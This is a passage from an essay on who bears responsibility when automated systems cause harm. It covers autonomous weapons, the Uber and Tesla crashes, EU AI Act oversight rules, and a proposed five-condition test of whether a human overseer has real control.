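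Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers after they have signalled their surrender. The programmers had warned that it might choose wrong targets, so he thought it unfair to blame them. The commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

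One reply is that the commander took a known risk. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Sparrow anticipated this reply and objected that it treats the machine like an inaccurate shell, and that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choice itself. His objection has some force if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon, but little if the commander knew that the weapon could not recognise surrender.

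Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave Sparrow a different answer in 2016, comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to survive all but the rarest floods, and if such a flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller argued that there can also be nobody to blame when a weapon fails, if its failure rate is within a reasonable limit. Those who set the limit are responsible for it, the makers for meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon only where the limit applies. This is a good answer if somebody measures the failure rate under realistic conditions, but armies publish few such measurements.

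The law can also set in advance who pays, as the Montreal Convention does for airline accidents. That compensates families but doesn't give them someone to blame. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that people who want to see someone punished may blame the wrong person.

Most accidents so far do not fit Matthias's description. In the Knight, Boeing and Patriot cases, several people had made identifiable mistakes, and the difficulty was deciding how much responsibility each person bore. A true gap arises only when the makers tested the machine properly, the users kept it within its limits, and it still did something nobody could have foreseen. Such gaps may become more common as more machines learn during use.

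### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission criticised the plant's design and management, but also said the accident would have been minor without human failures. Newspapers focused mainly on the operators'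 errors and gave less attention to a clogged filter that had been causing trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running.

Elish also argues that certification can direct blame towards a pilot. American guidance treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so only the pilot seems to have failed. Elish applies this to Air France 447, but the guidance is for small aircraft, so it is weak evidence of how regulators treated the Airbus involved.

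Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea and did not measure how often operators take the blame unfairly.

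### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

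| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| About 2 | By the NTSB's calculation, the last moment to brake hard and stop in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |
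| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross its path. Uber's engineers had made it wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. They had also designed it not to brake with full force if that would only soften a crash. They had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. According to Volvo's simulations, that braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

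The company had also weakened its human safeguard about five months earlier by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout.

Billeaud (2023) reports in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, and that with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job was to watch the road. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating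 Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

Elish's idea fits Vasquez's punishment better than it fits the control she had. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber's managers had months to prevent it. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

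### The verdict against Tesla

An American civil court has since divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

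The jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla because it found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped drivers become inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's part of the verdict was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which a court adds to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

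Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The plaintiffs answer that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

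Both arguments can be partly right, which is why a jury can divide the fault. A criminal court reaches a separate verdict on each defendant, and prosecutors have mostly charged drivers. For example, California prosecutors charged a driver with manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. Criminal cases alone give an exaggerated idea of how often the nearest person takes all the blame.

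### What the EU's law on human oversight covers

Courts decide who is responsible after harm occurs, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to make human control work before then. It requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that under the law they should also stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

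These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

Article 14 probably won't directly govern the autopilot, the rifle sight or the trading algorithm, even after those dates.

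| | How the AI Act treats it | Where the main duties come from |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Aviation products are high-risk if they use AI as a safety component, but Article 14 does not apply to them directly | Aviation safety law |
| Rifle sight | The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes | The law of armed conflict and national rules |
| Trading algorithm | The list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness, but not trading | Financial market law |

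Under the Act, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules, so similar duties could later apply to autopilots. The regulation that postponed the dates also amended the EU's main aviation safety law, as shown by its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Cars are in a similar position to aircraft, so Article 14 would not directly cover Uber's test car or Tesla's Autopilot either.

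Some of these machines, such as a conventional control loop or a simple schedule for splitting an order, may not count as AI under the Act, because it is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. Software that learned to recognise drones or predict prices would meet the definition. Knight's faulty program was conventional code, so a law about AI would probably not have applied to it.

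### Whether oversight rules can protect bad systems

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though experiments suggest they do it badly. He argued that such rules can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because an agency can adopt a poor system, defend it by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when the system fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using the algorithm first, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

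*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. Wilson and colleagues argue that a system that recommends whether to grant a loan has no control loop like the one that moves a robot, so readers can't tell from the phrase what the reviewer sees or can change. They advise readers to ask what effect the reviewer has on the decision and what evidence there is of that effect.

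The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. But some laws give firms a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm may try to escape the restriction by having an employee confirm each decision. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

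Green's test is mostly about whether people improve the decisions. A reviewer who does not make decisions more accurate may still help someone who wants to hear the reasons for a decision or appeal it. To do so, the reviewer must be able to explain the decision and get it changed, and an employee who only clicks "confirm" can do neither.

### What naming a responsible person can achieve

The usual reply to Green is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. An experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000 supports this. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not expect to justify anything. The experiment was too short to show whether the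 effect would fade over a career of watching a reliable machine.

Responsibility should also reach the people who can change the machine. Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. If it only counts money, it will pay when

$$C < s \cdot d \cdot H$$

$C$ is the yearly cost of the safeguard, $d$ is how much the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident, $H$ is the cost of the harm, and $s$ is the share of $H$ that the company expects to bear.

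A hypothetical company could pay $2 million a year to check that its operators are watching the road. The checks would lower the annual chance of an accident from 10 to 4 per cent, and an accident would do $50 million of harm, so they would prevent an expected $3 million of harm a year. The company will buy the checks if it expects to pay for all of the harm, but not if it expects to pay for 33 per cent, because they would then save it only about $1 million a year. It has even less reason to buy them if it expects the operator to take all the blame.

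This helps to explain the dispute over the punitive damages against Tesla, in which groups with a financial interest have argued on both sides. A trade association of manufacturers told the appeals court that the verdict punishes car makers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers later argued that punitive damages encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

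Tesla's 33 per cent share of the compensation implies that the total was about $129 million, so the verdict makes it pay almost twice the whole harm. A company that expected this after every crash might spend too much on safeguards or withdraw a useful feature. But many injured people never sue or cannot prove their case. If courts make the company pay for about half of the crashes in which it was at fault, a payment of twice the harm gives it roughly the right incentive, though nobody seems to know the real proportion.

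### A test of real control

A person can fairly answer for a machine's decision only as far as they could have changed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight depends on the organisation as well as on the person and the technology. Five conditions cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Information:** the person can see what the machine is doing and knows where it tends to fail.
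- **Time:** the person can check the decision before it takes effect.
- **Competence:** the person has the skill to judge the decision and has kept it in practice.
- **Authority:** the person can change the decision or stop the machine without asking someone who is unavailable.
- **Freedom from penalty:** the person will not suffer for intervening in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

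The captain of the Vincennes had good reason to doubt the last condition, because the Navy had ended another captain's career after his ship did not fire. The Uber operator appeared to meet all five conditions. That case shows that an organisation has to judge them over a whole shift, because someone who can watch the road competently for ten minutes may be unable to do it for hours.

A hospital might use a program to look for bleeding in head scans and require a junior radiologist on the night shift to confirm every result.

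| Condition | What the hospital's policy says | What happens at night |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The radiologist sees the scan and the program's answer | Nobody has told her that the program often misses small bleeds in older patients |
| Time | She reviews every scan | She has three minutes for each, and a careful reading takes eight |
| Competence | She is a qualified doctor | She has rarely read such scans without the program |
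| Authority | She can change any result | She cannot stop the program or call in a second reader |
| Freedom from penalty | Doctors should speak up | Managers rank doctors by speed and question those who often overrule the program |

One night, the program clears a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist confirms the result, and the patient goes home and dies. The hospital says that a doctor made the final decision, which is true, but the family learns little from it. The radiologist helped cause the death and should explain how she read the scan. If the bleed was hard to see in three minutes, she deserves little of the blame, and most of the blame belongs to the managers who set her workload. The hospital should pay compensation, and the program's maker should share the cost if it knew about the weakness and did not disclose it.

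The radiologist gets 80 scans in an eight-hour shift and spends half of it on urgent calls. That leaves 240 minutes, enough to read 30 scans properly, so telling her to be more careful would not solve the problem. The hospital could give her the 30 scans that most need a doctor, such as those of older patients, and let the program clear the other 50 alone. A named manager would then have to answer for that choice and have specialists recheck a sample of the program's scans each week. The patients whose scans only the program reads would lose a check that was already too quick to be worth much, but the hospital would need evidence that the program is safe enough without that check. Without such evidence, it needs more radiologists at night.
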